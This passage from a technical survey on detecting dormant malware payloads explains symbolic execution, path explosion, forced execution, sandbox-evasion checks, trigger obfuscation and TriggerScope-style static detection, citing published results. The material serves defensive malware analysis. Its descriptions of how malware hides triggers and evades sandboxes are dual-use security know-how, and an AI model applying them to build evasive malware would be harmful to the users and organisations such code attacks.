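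The figures may also understate what the method can do. Moser and colleagues stopped each analysis after 100 seconds, when 42% of the samples still had unexplored paths. Saving or restoring a snapshot took only 4 milliseconds and 3.5 megabytes on average, but running the paths took much longer. A worm that scans for new victims in an endless loop uses the full 20 seconds allowed for each path, so the tool has time for only about five such paths. *Analyzing Malicious Code and Infrastructure* (Moser, 2009) repeats these results two years later, without a longer run that would show how much the time limit affected them.

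### Treating the trigger input as unknown

Brumley and colleagues independently developed a similar tool, MineSweeper, at about the same time. Moser and colleagues' tool always runs the program on a specific input and changes that input when necessary. MineSweeper uses symbolic execution, a technique King introduced in 1976 that runs a program on unknowns instead of values. If x is unknown, the instruction "add 4 to x" produces the expression x + 4, and a later test for whether the result exceeds 55 produces the condition x + 4 > 55.

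First, the analyst chooses which inputs to treat as unknown, such as the result of the Windows function that returns the local time. If the analyst has no idea what the trigger might be, MineSweeper monitors which inputs the program reads and asks the analyst about each one. MineSweeper then runs the program in an emulator, building formulas only for instructions that use an unknown and running the rest normally on ordinary values. This keeps the formulas short. In the programs that Brumley and colleagues tested, at most about one instruction in 20,000 involved an unknown.

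At a branch that depends on an unknown, execution could continue in either direction. Let F be the path constraint so far and e the condition that the branch tests. MineSweeper forms two new path constraints,

F ∧ e and F ∧ ¬e,

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". It sends both to a constraint solver called STP. If the solver finds values for one of them, MineSweeper adds that path to a list of paths to explore further. It later picks a path from the list and continues along it to the next such branch.

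The small program modelled on MyDoom, which attacks only at 10:06 on 9 November, shows how little work this can take. On the way to the attack, the solver receives these four path constraints:

1. day = 9
2. day = 9 ∧ hour = 10
3. day = 9 ∧ hour = 10 ∧ month = 11
4. day = 9 ∧ hour = 10 ∧ month = 11 ∧ minute = 6

MineSweeper also runs a query for the opposite outcome at each branch, such as day ≠ 9, so the complete search takes eight queries. All four opposite outcomes lead straight to the exit.

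A tester who guesses has to get all four numbers right at once, which means picking the right one of the 525,600 minutes in the year. MineSweeper passes one test at a time and keeps the numbers it has already found, so each additional test adds one query instead of multiplying the number of guesses by 12 or 60. The two 32-bit numbers that would take 58 million years to guess would take two queries, provided that the program compares each of them with a constant that is readable in its code.

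The four queries have to come in order, though, because MineSweeper analyzes only the instructions that run. It finds the test on the hour only after an execution has passed the test on the day.

Finally, MineSweeper runs the original program again. When the program reads the system time, MineSweeper intercepts the call and returns 10:06 on 9 November. This replay checks the formulas, because an error in them would keep the attack from starting. It also solves the problem with the NetSky variant whose only attack date was in February 2004, since the real date no longer matters.

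### How well MineSweeper worked

Brumley and colleagues tested MineSweeper on two email worms, a keylogger, and TFN, a tool that floods servers with traffic when its operator sends a command.

| Program | Trigger input | Branches that depend on it | Total time | Time in the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom | Date and time | 11 | 28 min | 2.2 min |
| NetSky | Date and time | 6 | 9 min | 0.3 min |
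| Perfect Keylogger | Window title | 2 | 2 min | Under 0.1 min |
| TFN | Network data | 14 | 21 min | 6.5 min |

For MyDoom, solving the constraints gave two attack dates, 1 and 3 February 2004, and the date the worm stops spreading, 12 February. The antivirus company Symantec had published the same attack dates. For NetSky, MineSweeper recovered the three-hour window on 26 February 2004, which Symantec had also described. The analysis worked even though both worms were packed.

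The two minutes for Perfect Keylogger do not include some manual work. The program searches the window title for a keyword with a standard library function, which compares the text one character at a time. MineSweeper treated every character comparison as a new branch and made very slow progress. Brumley and colleagues then wrote a short formula by hand for what the whole function does, and the analysis finished quickly. Moser and colleagues' tool handles the same problem by recognising the pattern of a string comparison and trying only two cases, one where the first characters differ and one where the whole strings match.

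Brumley and colleagues could check their answers against documented triggers, but only for these four programs. Moser and colleagues had a much larger, unselected set but no list of what it contained, so nobody knows what share of the payloads their search missed. Neither study therefore gives a detection rate for unknown malware.

Researchers have continued to develop the technique. *Synergistic Directed Execution and LLM-Driven Analysis for Zero-Day AI-Generated Malware Detection* (2026) traces a line of tools from King's work to angr and Triton, two general-purpose programs for analysing software without its source code. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey, describes a more direct descendant called Malverse, which solves for the inputs and function results that lead to malicious behaviour, then patches those values into the malware so that the behaviour appears. The survey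 lists large search spaces, checks that detect analysis, and dependence on the environment as remaining obstacles. Moser and colleagues had already encountered the problem of large search spaces when their 100 seconds ran out.

### What the solver's answer proves

The solver can return three answers, and it is easy to read too much into two of them.

"Satisfiable" means the solver has found values that meet the path constraint. MineSweeper can test these values by replaying the program, so an analyst does not have to rely on the solver's answer alone.

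"Unsatisfiable" means that no values of the unknowns can take the program along that exact path. It does not mean that the code at the end of the path can never run, because another path may lead to the same place. Imagine a program that subtracts 12 from any hour above 12 and attacks if the result is 0. On the path that includes the subtraction, the constraint is

hour > 12 ∧ hour − 12 = 0,

which is impossible, since the second part requires the hour to be exactly 12. A tester who stopped there would declare the attack unreachable. On the path without the subtraction, the constraint is hour ≤ 12 ∧ hour = 0, and the program attacks at midnight. To show that the payload cannot run, the solver would have to rule out every path that leads to it, and a program with loops can have an enormous number of these (see "How much of a program can a search cover?").

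Even then, the proof would cover only the inputs that the analyst chose to treat as unknown. Every other input keeps the value it had on the test machine. For example, the Kriz virus looks for the file KRIZED.TT6 and exits if it is missing. If the test machine lacks that file and the analyst treats only the clock as unknown, the virus always exits before it tests for 25 December, so the search never finds the payload.

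The third possibility is that the solver runs out of time or memory, in which case MineSweeper drops the path and moves on. The path may be impossible, or a simple trigger value may exist that the solver did not find in time. Brumley and colleagues found that division, for example, makes formulas take much longer to solve. More time may help in such cases, but not when the program compares a cryptographic hash of the input with a stored value, because nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a good hash. For branches like this, Brumley and colleagues suggest continuing into the code behind the test without a solution. The analyst can then see what the payload would do, but not whether any input would start it.

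## How much of a program can a search cover?

### Path explosion

A solver deals with one path at a time, so the number of paths limits how much of a program a search can cover. The small program modelled on MyDoom exits at the first failed test, so with 30 tests it would have only 31 paths. If a program instead continues after each test whatever the outcome, each independent test doubles the number of paths, and 30 tests produce 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Researchers call this growth path explosion.

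Two runs can cover all 60 outcomes of those 30 tests, one in which every test succeeds and one in which every test fails. Running every path takes far longer. At 20 seconds per path, the limit Moser and colleagues set, one machine would need about 680 years. At a thousandth of a second per path, it would need 12 days, but with ten more tests it would need 35 years.

Loops make the problem worse. *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that in KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution tool, each further pass through a loop counts as a new path because it adds new conditions to the path constraint. If a loop reads 100 unknown characters and checks whether each one is a capital letter, it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A search can spend all its time in such a loop and never reach the date check after it.

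### Full coverage without the payload

Covering every branch is much easier than running every path, but it can miss a payload that depends on a combination of outcomes. Here is an example:

```
folder = "temp"
action = list_files
if month == 12:
    folder = "documents"
if language == "German":
    action = delete_files
action(folder)
```

This program deletes the user's documents when it runs on a German-language computer in December. Suppose a tester runs it on an English-language computer in December and on a German-language one in July. The first run lists the documents and the second deletes some temporary files. Together, the two runs execute every instruction and basic block and produce both outcomes of both tests. Coverage is therefore 100% by all of these measures, although neither run deletes the documents.

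Most of the payloads described so far are easier to reach, because they sit in blocks of their own behind a branch. A search that covers every block has to run such a payload at least once. In practice, searches of real malware rarely get that far, and the missing few per cent may be the part that matters. Park, Sahin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Behavior Dispatchers for Malware Analysis*, make the related point that a search can achieve high coverage without reaching a program's core malicious logic. (Researchers have proposed a similar measure for neural networks; see "Does a neural network have branches to explore?")

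### Fewer unknowns and merged states

The simplest way to narrow a search is to treat fewer inputs as unknown, because the search splits only at branches that depend on an unknown. If 5 of the 30 tests depend on the clock and the other 25 on files and settings, an analyst who treats only the clock as unknown has 2⁵ = 32 paths to explore. The programs that Brumley and colleagues tested had at most 14 branches that depended on an unknown, so each had at most 2¹⁴ = 16,384 paths if it passed each branch once. However, the search will miss a payload that also depends on an input the analyst left fixed, as the Kriz virus illustrates.

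Another option is to merge paths that meet again. For each path, a symbolic execution tool keeps a state, made up of the memory contents and the conditions collected so far. In the program above, the paths split at the test on the month and meet again at the test on the language. The tool can combine the two states there by recording that the folder is "documents" if the month is 12 and "temp" otherwise. It can do the same for the action after the second test, which leaves one state instead of four. The analyst can then use the solver to check whether the program can ever delete files in "documents". The solver returns the month 12 and the language German.

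With 30 tests in a row, merging leaves one state instead of 1.07 billion. However, the formula in that state contains all 30 conditions, so the solver must handle the combinations that the tool no longer lists. This works well for simple conditions, but complicated ones can take longer to solve together than separately. The analyst also has to know what to ask, which in the example means first suspecting that the program deletes documents.

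### Fuzzing with help from a solver

Fuzzing means running a program on a large number of altered or random inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer such as AFL keeps every input that reaches new code and changes it further, so it can reach deeper code step by step without solving any formulas. It is fast, but it gets stuck at comparisons with an exact value, such as a 32-bit number.

Driller, a tool from 2016, combines AFL with symbolic execution. It works as follows.

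1. The fuzzer runs until it stops finding new code.
2. Symbolic execution follows the path that one of the fuzzer's inputs takes, but treats the input as unknown.
3. Wherever that path passes a branch with an outcome that no run has covered, the solver looks for an input that produces it.
4. The fuzzer receives the new inputs and continues from there.

This limits path explosion because symbolic execution stays close to paths that the fuzzer has already found. The solver is needed only for the few comparisons that the fuzzer cannot satisfy.

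The design of fuzzers suits programs that read a single file or message, but malware may read the clock, the registry and a server's replies in the same run. A fuzzer would have to supply all of these and reset the machine after each run, which would make it much slower.

### Whole systems and single programs

A program constantly asks the operating system for things such as memory, files and the time, and a search has to provide answers. S2E, a platform from 2011, runs an entire virtual machine with a real operating system. It explores several paths only in the part of the software that the analyst selects and runs everything else on ordinary values. The answers therefore come from the operating system itself, but the tool has to keep track of a whole machine for every path. (For a comparison with forced execution, see "What does forcing a branch reveal, and what does it lose?")

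angr loads only the program and replaces many operating-system functions with short models of what they do. This takes less computing, but a missing or inaccurate model leads to wrong path constraints.

Park and colleagues tried angr on 75 malware samples from nine families, with limits of 12 hours and 150 gigabytes of memory. It revealed hidden behaviour in only one family, upatre, which downloads and runs other malware. Path explosion and lack of memory explain some of the failures, but probably not most of them. On three of the families, with 57 of the 75 samples, angr stopped within 20 seconds, and more time would not have helped. In one of these families it could not emulate a memory operation, and in the other two it reached path constraints that no input could satisfy.

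### Starting close to the payload

Park and colleagues then started the search nearer to the malicious code. They noticed that malware often compares one value, such as a command from its operator, with a series of expected values and takes a different action for each. They call this code a behaviour dispatcher and built a tool, BDHunter, to find it.

The bot Dexter shows why starting a search partway through a program can help. In simplified form, Dexter checks the Windows version, receives a message, decrypts and verifies it, and then passes the result to a dispatcher, which compares it with the commands for updating, checking in and downloading. A search from the start of the program gets stuck at the decryption, but one that begins at the dispatcher only has to solve three text comparisons. The analyst then learns which commands the bot accepts, but not how to produce an encrypted message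 that would deliver one to a real copy.

BDHunter scans the unpacked code for runs of at least three basic blocks in which most blocks contain a comparison and the comparisons share a variable. It also detects loops that look up a command in a table. Park and colleagues chose the thresholds using a separate set of 52 malware programs. They then collected 7,147 samples, of which 3,943 were usable after automatic unpacking, and checked a random 302 of these by hand.

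BDHunter found at least one real dispatcher in 280 of the 302 samples. It ranks its candidates, and a real dispatcher was among the first 20 in 77.4% of those 280 samples. An analyst may therefore have to look at 20 pieces of code, which is still far less than reading the whole program. One of the samples, for example, contained 7,927 functions.

Next, Park and colleagues used the dispatchers to guide concolic execution, which runs a program on actual inputs and collects path constraints. They gave it 15 minutes for each of the 75 samples that angr had struggled with. Across the nine families, it revealed 13 malicious behaviours, compared with 5 for the same engine without the dispatchers and 1 for angr. They report these results as 2.6 and 13 times as many behaviours, but the counts are too small to support such precise ratios.

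The comparison also favours BDHunter, because all 75 samples came from the group where it had already found a dispatcher for remote commands. But the engine without dispatchers needed extra manual work to reach three of its five behaviours. If the solver failed, the engine could force a branch, so some of the 13 behaviours may have appeared without a trigger value.

Only 18 of the 302 samples had a dispatcher that depended on time. This does not show that time bombs are rare, because a payload with a single date check does not fit the pattern BDHunter looks for. The tool would probably miss a Windows program with Michelangelo's trigger, for example.

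### Recognising code that another sample has run

Malware authors reuse code, so a payload that stays dormant in one sample may already have run in another. *Identifying Dormant Functionality in Malware Programs* (Milani Comparetti, Salvaneschi and colleagues, 2010) uses this overlap to find dormant payloads without searching for their triggers. Its tool, Reanimator, monitors a sample in a sandbox until the sample does something recognisable, such as sending spam or recording keystrokes. It traces the data involved back to the instructions responsible, removes general-purpose library code, and adds instructions that can only run together with the rest. It then stores the structure of this code as a model and searches for it in other samples after they have unpacked themselves in memory.

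Milani Comparetti and colleagues made ten such models from four samples. They tested the six from a single bot, rbot, on 14,761 samples that had communicated over the chat system many bots used. The table compares how many samples showed each behaviour in the sandbox with how many Reanimator found to have matching code.

| Behaviour | Seen in the sandbox | Matching code found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
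| Opening a backdoor | 2,854 | 1,061 | 543 |
| Sending spam | 207 | 613 | 0 |
| Intercepting network traffic | 163 | 474 | 0 |
| Ending other programs | 4 | 462 | 0 |
| Recording keystrokes | 0 | 413 | 0 |
| Flooding a target with traffic | 0 | 513 | 0 |

For five of the six behaviours, Reanimator and the sandbox found no samples in common. For example, 163 samples intercepted network traffic in the sandbox, but none matched Reanimator's model of that behaviour, because they used different code. The model's 474 matches were all in samples that had not intercepted traffic in the sandbox. Reanimator therefore adds to what a sandbox finds but cannot replace it, and for backdoors the sandbox found far more.

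The matches seem reliable. None of the ten models matched any of 1,949 ordinary Windows system files. Milani Comparetti and colleagues also compared the six rbot models with the source code of 207 other bots. They found 14 cases in which Reanimator missed code that was present, but none of the five doubtful matches they checked was false. The number of matches depends on how the models are built. When the models included only instructions that had run, the number of matches for intercepting traffic fell from 474 to 117. Most of the models failed when the code was compiled with another manufacturer's compiler.

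Matching took about a quarter of a second per sample, so it is practical for large collections. But Reanimator cannot find a time bomb or logic bomb until one sample containing the same code has run that code in the sandbox. Milani Comparetti and colleagues suggest using path exploration to trigger the code the first time. A slow search of one sample would then help find the same code in all its variants, although it would be of little use against a bomb written for a single company.

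### Programs written to resist the search

Malware authors can also overload a solver with only a small change to a program. In *Linear Obfuscation to Combat Symbolic Execution*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2011) automatically rewrote trigger conditions to give a search a huge number of additional paths. They report that symbolic execution would need hundreds of hours to work out the condition, while the programs grew by less than 100 bytes.

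The method hides only the trigger condition. The payload remains in the program unencrypted, so an analyst can still read it or force the program to run it. Wang and colleagues also concede that an analyst who knows the technique might recognise the added code.

Disguising a program's code can also make BDHunter less effective. Park and colleagues tested it on 20 small programs they had disguised with a freely available tool. BDHunter still found all the dispatchers when the tool replaced instructions with equivalent ones, and it succeeded on 17 programs when the tool added false branches. When the tool rearranged the whole order of execution, BDHunter found the complete dispatcher in only 7 programs and parts of it in the other 13.

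### Language models as guides

Since 2025, several groups have used language models to decide where a search should go next. The most detailed results come from KLEECopilot, an extension of KLEE by Chen and colleagues. A language model reads the source code and marks lines that might contain security errors. The search then moves toward the marked lines and leaves any loop that contains no marked lines.

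Each search strategy ran five times for ten hours on 12 ordinary programs, including curl and make. On average, KLEECopilot covered 42% more basic blocks and 126% more lines of code than EMPC, a recent strategy designed for high coverage. The gains were uneven, and on one image-processing program KLEECopilot covered far fewer blocks than its competitors.

The number of errors found improved much less. KLEECopilot found 87 distinct errors, compared with 70 for EMPC and 81 for a strategy built into KLEE that picks paths at random. Most were minor. Chen and colleagues reported 18 to the programs' developers, who confirmed 12. The choice of language model mattered more. With four of the seven models they tried, the tool found 87 errors, and with the other three it found between 54 and 60, even though it covered about the same amount of code each time. These results are good evidence that coverage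 is a poor substitute for counting the errors a search finds.

In *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026), searches guided by a language model covered 91.3% of the branches in artificial test programs in an hour, compared with 75.6% without the model, and needed 43% fewer calls to the solver. The gain in coverage was smaller for *FunFuzz* (2026), which uses a language model to write test programs for compilers. After 24 hours, it had covered about 4% more lines of the compiler GCC than Kitten, a fuzzer that starts from a prepared collection of programs.

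Language models do not always help. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) found that giving the model more examples in its instructions raised coverage for some programs and lowered it for others. A model is also a poor replacement for the search. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?* (2025), GPT-4o correctly predicted the path with the most constraints in 4 of 20 programs.

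All of these studies used ordinary software. A model that marks likely programming errors may not recognise a payload, which can be correct code that deletes files. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* still lists multi-stage checks in malware as an open problem for symbolic execution.

*A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) did test language models on malware, but used them to skip the checks instead of solving them. A model reads a record of the instructions that ran before a sample quit, and proposes where the sandbox should intervene to keep the sample running. The best combination of model and prompt revealed at least one new behaviour in 27.5% of 334 samples that showed signs of evading analysis. All 16 combinations together did so in 79%, but this took 13,778 sandbox runs, about 41 per sample.

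## What does forcing a branch reveal, and what does it lose?

In forced execution, a tool sets the outcome of a branch regardless of the input and lets the program continue from there. This requires neither a trigger value nor a solver, so a hash comparison that a solver couldn't handle is no harder to pass than a date check. However, forcing a branch may put the program in a state it could never reach by itself, and the tool has to keep it from crashing.

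*A Forced Sampled Execution Approach to Kernel Rootkit Identification* (Wilhelm and Chiueh, 2007) used an early version of forced execution to identify kernel rootkits, which are malware that hides in the core of the operating system. According to *X-Force* (Peng, Deng and colleagues, 2014), that version ignored all branch outcomes and ended a run as soon as an error occurred. The X-Force tool forces only a few branches per run and repairs most errors.

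### Keeping a forced run alive

X-Force first runs the program on random input and records the branches it passes. It then runs the program many more times, each time forcing one or a few branches that depend on input and letting the rest execute normally.

Peng and colleagues illustrate this with malware that hijacks DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

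```
entry = none
x = receive_number()
if condition_C(x):
    entry = new_record()
if code_red_bit(x):
    entry.name = make_name(date, dictionary_file)
    table[x] = entry.name
if x in table:
    redirect(table[x])
```

Suppose the random number fails all three tests, so the first run does no harm. X-Force then forces only the second test to succeed.

1. The program tries to build a domain name from a dictionary file. The file is missing, so X-Force supplies random characters.
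2. The program tries to write the name into `entry`, which does not exist because the first test failed. Normally it would crash here. X-Force allocates a block of memory and makes `entry` point to it.
3. The program stores the name in the table. The third test now succeeds without help, and the program redirects the random domain.

A solver could find a suitable number x, but it would also have to treat the missing dictionary as an unknown, which can make the formulas very complicated.

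The repair in step 2 must cover every pointer (a stored memory address) that depends on the invalid one. If `entry` holds the invalid address 0, a pointer to a field 4 bytes further on holds 4. If the new block starts at address 5,000, X-Force must change them to 5,000 and 5,004. It therefore tracks which pointers the program calculated from one another by addition or subtraction.

Peng and colleagues first tried simpler ways to handle errors. Ending a run at the first error did not work, because errors are very common without real input. Skipping the faulty instruction caused errors later in the run.

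### Choosing which branches to force

X-Force has three search strategies. The last column of the table applies their growth rates to a program with 30 independent tests, like the one in the previous section.

| Strategy | When it forces another branch | Approximate number of runs for 30 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | No run has covered the other outcome | At most 31 |
| Quadratic | The current run has revealed new targets of calculated function calls | Up to about 900 |
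| Exponential | Always | 1.07 billion |

The exponential search is practical only for a small part of a program. For malware, Peng and colleagues used the linear search, which aims to cover each branch outcome once.

The linear search can therefore miss the payload in the earlier example, which runs only in December on a German-language computer. The search forces each test in a separate run and then marks both branches as covered.

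*PMP* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar problem in the compiler gcc. One of its functions checks two pieces of text in turn and exits if either is empty. Both are empty in a forced run. The linear search forces the first check to succeed, marks that branch as covered, and lets the program exit at the second check.

### What X-Force found

Peng and colleagues tested X-Force on ten malware samples. They counted call sites, the places where a program calls a library function, such as one that deletes a file or opens a connection. The table shows five of the ten samples.

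| Sample | Packed or obfuscated | Static disassembly | Normal run | X-Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dg003.exe | Yes | 808 | 546 | 1,750 |
| PWSteal.F | Yes | 9 | 28 | 94 |
| BOUNCER | Yes | 24 | 39 | 562 |
| GREENCAT | No | 303 | 114 | 302 |
| WARP | No | 495 | 156 | 414 |

X-Force finds many more call sites than static disassembly only when a sample is packed or obfuscated. For other samples, a disassembler finds about as many or more, but it does not show the values the program passes to each function.

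The sample dg003.exe waits for commands from a server that was no longer active when Peng and colleagues examined the sample. In about five hours and 800 runs, X-Force revealed several behaviours that an earlier published analysis had not mentioned, including restarting the computer and deleting every file on the disk. X-Force records which files the malware tries to delete but does not delete them. The malware uses its own algorithm to decrypt each command, so Peng and colleagues consider it infeasible for a solver to construct a valid one.

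X-Force also ran 12 ordinary programs from a standard benchmark. On gcc, it took 26,606 runs and about 48 hours to cover 227,546 instructions, compared with 157,451 for all the benchmark's own inputs. S2E, the symbolic execution platform, covered 740 of gcc's 46,487 basic blocks, or less than 2%, because it got stuck in the loops that read its input of 64 unknown characters. The X-Force figure counts instructions and the S2E figure counts blocks, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it.

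X-Force was slow, however. It builds on a monitoring tool called Pin, and on average it ran 473 times slower than Pin alone. You et al. cite this figure as the slowdown compared with a normal run, but that slowdown must be larger, because Pin itself slows a program down.

X-Force also failed on one of the 12 programs, an interpreter for the programming language Perl called perlbmk, where it missed more than half of the instructions that ordinary inputs reach. The interpreter turns a Perl program into a tree that determines which functions run next. Forcing the branches in the code that builds the tree did not produce enough different trees. You et al. later ran X-Force on a Linux build of the same program and covered 89% of its instructions, so the failure may depend on the build. It still illustrates a general weakness of forcing a branch, which does not create the data that the code behind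 the branch needs.

### Preparing the memory in advance

You and colleagues built PMP to avoid the overhead of tracking pointers. Before the run, PMP reserves a block of memory, 4 megabytes in their tests, and fills it with random addresses within the block. It also sets uninitialised variables to such addresses. If the program follows an invalid pointer, it lands in the block and reads another address there, which it can follow without leaving the block. In their example, the program reads address 8, finds 14,416 there, and can safely use that as the next address.

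Filling the block with zeros would also prevent crashes, but then unrelated pointers would all lead to address 0 and the program would overwrite its own data. With random numbers, the chance that two given pointers share an address is

8 / 4,194,304 = 1 / 524,288,

because each address takes up 8 bytes. This is very low for one pair, but 1,000 invalid pointers form 499,500 pairs, so about one collision is likely. PMP therefore runs each path twice with different random numbers and accepts only results that both runs agree on.

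PMP completed 12.6 runs per second on the benchmark programs, 84 times as many as X-Force's 0.15. For gcc, this shortened the search from four days to 58 minutes. The two tools covered similar shares of instructions, 83.8% for PMP and 82.7% for X-Force, because both used the linear search.

On malware, PMP was only 9.8 times faster than X-Force, but the speed mattered more because each sample had a limit of five minutes. Wei You and colleagues tested 400 Linux samples from 2016 to 2018 and counted the distinct sequences of requests each made to the operating system. PMP found an average of 133 per sample, X-Force 67, and Cuckoo, a widely used sandbox, 42. PMP reached one bot's payload only after forcing 28 branches, most of them in the exchange by which the bot identifies itself to its server. X-Force did not reach that payload within five minutes. The counts do not show how many of the sequences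 were harmful, or how many could occur in a real run.

### Forcing scripts

Scripts need a different kind of repair, because they usually fail when an object is missing or has the wrong type. *JSForce* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017), built for JavaScript, creates a fake object whenever a script refers to one that does not exist. It then infers the object's type from how the script uses it, so the object becomes a number if the script adds it to a number, or a function if the script calls it. JSForce also runs delayed code immediately, so a time bomb that relies on a timer runs without the delay.

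Hu and colleagues added JSForce to jsunpack, an existing detector of malicious scripts, without changing its detection rules. The detector found 21,006 of 172,995 malicious web pages, up from 2,443 without JSForce. Detections of malicious PDF files rose only from 6,338 to 6,645. Even with JSForce, the detector found only 12% of the malicious pages, so forcing does not replace good detection rules.

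Much of the improvement probably came from the fake objects. Hu and colleagues examined 10,975 scripts that jsunpack detected only with JSForce. Without JSForce, 96.5% of them stopped with an error in all six browser and language settings that jsunpack tries.

Forced execution also exists for other languages and systems. *DexLego* (2018) uses it for Android apps. It starts from the branches an earlier run missed and clears any error that would stop the app. For Python malware, *PyFEX* (2026) copies the running process at each branch, so one copy follows the actual outcome and the other takes the opposite one. If the malware unpacks further code, PyFEX forces the branches in that code too.

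### Passing checks for a sandbox or debugger

Many malicious programs look for signs that an analyst is watching and behave harmlessly if they find any. *MalGene* (Kirat and Vigna, 2015) started with 2,810 samples that hid their behaviour from the emulator Anubis but not from a second test system. Kirat and Vigna ran each sample on both, found where its requests to the operating system began to differ, and examined the comparisons just before that point. One sample read the name of the hard disk and compared it with "qemu", the name of the emulator that Anubis is based on.

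Kirat and Vigna's tool sorted the samples into 78 groups by technique. The largest group, with 898 samples, detected the emulator by how it handles errors. Another 582 samples measured how long requests to the operating system took.

An analyst could disguise the sandbox against each technique separately, for example by renaming the disk or correcting the clock. Forced execution doesn't require the analyst to know what the malware is looking for. The check usually ends in a branch that either quits or continues, and the tool forces the program to continue. Analysts also do this by hand in a debugger, but Sui and colleagues point out that modern malware often spreads its checks over several stages.

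Wei You and colleagues compared forcing branches with disguising the sandbox, using a variant of Mirai, which infects internet-connected devices. The malware quits if the computer started less than 128 seconds ago, as a freshly started sandbox has. It then looks for existing start-up scripts before adding itself to one. A version of the Cuckoo sandbox with an accelerated clock passed the first check but failed the second, because the test machine had no such scripts. PMP and X-Force, which force branches, passed both checks.

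Forcing also helps when the malware is not looking for a sandbox. PWSteal.F steals passwords saved in Internet Explorer and Firefox, and does nothing if it finds none. It appeared harmless in Anubis, probably because nobody had saved passwords there. X-Force revealed the theft after exploring 30 paths.

Forcing a branch works only if the result of the check decides which branch runs. If the malware calculates a decryption key from the disk's name, forcing it to continue on the wrong machine produces unusable code (see "What happens when the trigger is also the decryption key?").

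### The price of ignoring the input

A forced run may follow an infeasible path, one that no input can produce. Here is a harmless program that backs up the user's documents on the first of the month and clears temporary files on the second:

```
folder = "temp"
if day == 1:
    folder = "documents"
    back_up(folder)
if day == 2:
    delete_files(folder)
```

If a tool forces both tests to succeed, the program deletes the documents. This can never happen in a real run, because it would require day = 1 ∧ day = 2. In the earlier program with the tests for December and a German-language computer, forcing both tests also deletes the documents, but there the threat is real. The forced runs alone do not show the difference, but a solver can. (Forcing the internal state of a neural network raises a similar doubt; see "Can a model's hidden behaviour be exposed without finding its trigger?")

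Peng and colleagues give two reasons for considering infeasible paths a minor problem. The first is that X-Force forces very few branches, about 13 of 29,847 in an average run of gcc, though a single impossible outcome is enough to make a path infeasible. The second, stronger reason is that most of the forced tests only checked whether a file had opened or a setting was present, which could easily be true on another computer. They had not measured how many forced paths were feasible, and proposed using symbolic execution to find out.

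Hu and colleagues ran JSForce on 47,592 pages from 100 popular websites and got nine false alarms, all of which they attributed to an overly loose detection rule. This is some indirect evidence that infeasible paths rarely make harmless scripts look malicious, at least to a detector that searches for specific signs of attack. An analyst who treats every deleted file as suspicious would probably get more false alarms.

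Even on a feasible path, the data may be meaningless. In the DNS example, X-Force reveals that the malware redirects a domain, but the domain's name is random. Peng and colleagues consider the name unimportant as long as the hijacking becomes visible. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether the program is malicious, but a network administrator who wants to protect the affected domain needs the real name. PMP showed that a ransomware sample replaces files with encrypted copies. The forced run could not reveal the key an attacker would use, because the sample expects it on the command line.

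Forced execution also does not reveal the trigger value, such as the date or command that would start the payload, or whether the payload can run at all without forcing. It does produce a list of the branches it forced and the outcome it forced at each, so an analyst knows where to look for the trigger condition.

An analyst can accept these losses when asking what a suspicious program might do, for example to choose which samples to study first or which files to protect. To warn users of an attack date or prove in court that a payload could have run, the analyst needs an input that triggers the payload in an unforced run. The forced path is a good starting point for a solver to find that input. Malverse, the tool described in *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, uses a solver from the start.

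## Can a logic bomb be recognised by reading the code?

A payload that never runs in a test is usually still in the file, so someone who reads the code can find it without triggering it, as Dragon Sector did with the Newag trains and Socket with the NuGet packages. A tool that does this automatically for a whole app store has to distinguish triggers from the many harmless checks in ordinary programs. Most of the tools below attempt this for Android apps, whose bytecode (compact instructions for a virtual machine) is easier to analyse than the machine code of a Windows program.

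### What gives a trigger away

Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues (2016), in *TriggerScope*, imagine a navigation app for soldiers. In simplified form, it contains this code:

```
now = read_clock()
if now > date(2016, 12, 22):
    route = request_long_route()
else:
    route = request_short_route()
show(route)
```

After 22 December 2016, the app sends soldiers on a detour. It needs no unusual permissions, and it sends their location only to the server it has always used, so a detector that looks for suspicious actions would find none. The date check is odd, though, because a navigation app has little reason to compare today's date with a fixed one.

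TriggerScope, the tool that Fratantonio and colleagues built, therefore concentrates on the check. It looks for conditions that hold only in rare circumstances, such as a comparison of the current date with a constant, of the phone's location with a fixed area, or of an incoming text message with a fixed word. It flags an app only if such a condition also controls a sensitive operation, but its definition of "sensitive" includes most uses of the network or the file system.

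### How TriggerScope works

The first step is to recover what each check means. In bytecode, the date check above becomes a test of whether a stored value is zero, because a separate function compares the dates. TriggerScope uses symbolic execution to follow the values without running the app. It labels the current time "#now", the current location "#here" and the text of a message "#sms/#body", and records every operation on them. It can then determine that the stored value represents whether #now is after 22 December 2016.

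Next, TriggerScope works out what must be true for each basic block to run. It goes backwards from the block to the start of the function, joining the conditions along a path with "and" and those of alternative paths with "or". Let p be the date check and q whatever must hold for the program to get as far as that check. The request for the long route runs if p ∧ q. The last line, which shows the route, runs after either request, so its condition is

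(p ∧ q) ∨ (¬p ∧ q) = q.

The unsimplified formula contains p, so without the simplification the tool would treat showing the route, and everything after it, as dependent on the date.

TriggerScope then classifies the conditions. It numbers successive readings of the clock to distinguish fixed dates from timers, which are not suspicious in themselves; a game may use one to do something every few seconds. It also discards comparisons with 0 or −1, which programmers typically use to check whether a date has been stored.

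Finally, TriggerScope checks whether the code guarded by a suspicious condition performs a sensitive operation, directly or through the functions it calls. It also follows indirect links, such as when the date check only sets a variable called "expired" and another part of the app tests that variable before deleting files.

### Results on harmless and malicious apps

Fratantonio and colleagues collected 9,582 apps from the Google Play store that use the clock, the location or incoming text messages. TriggerScope finished analysing about 9,300 of them within the one-hour limit per app, and flagged 35, or 0.38%.

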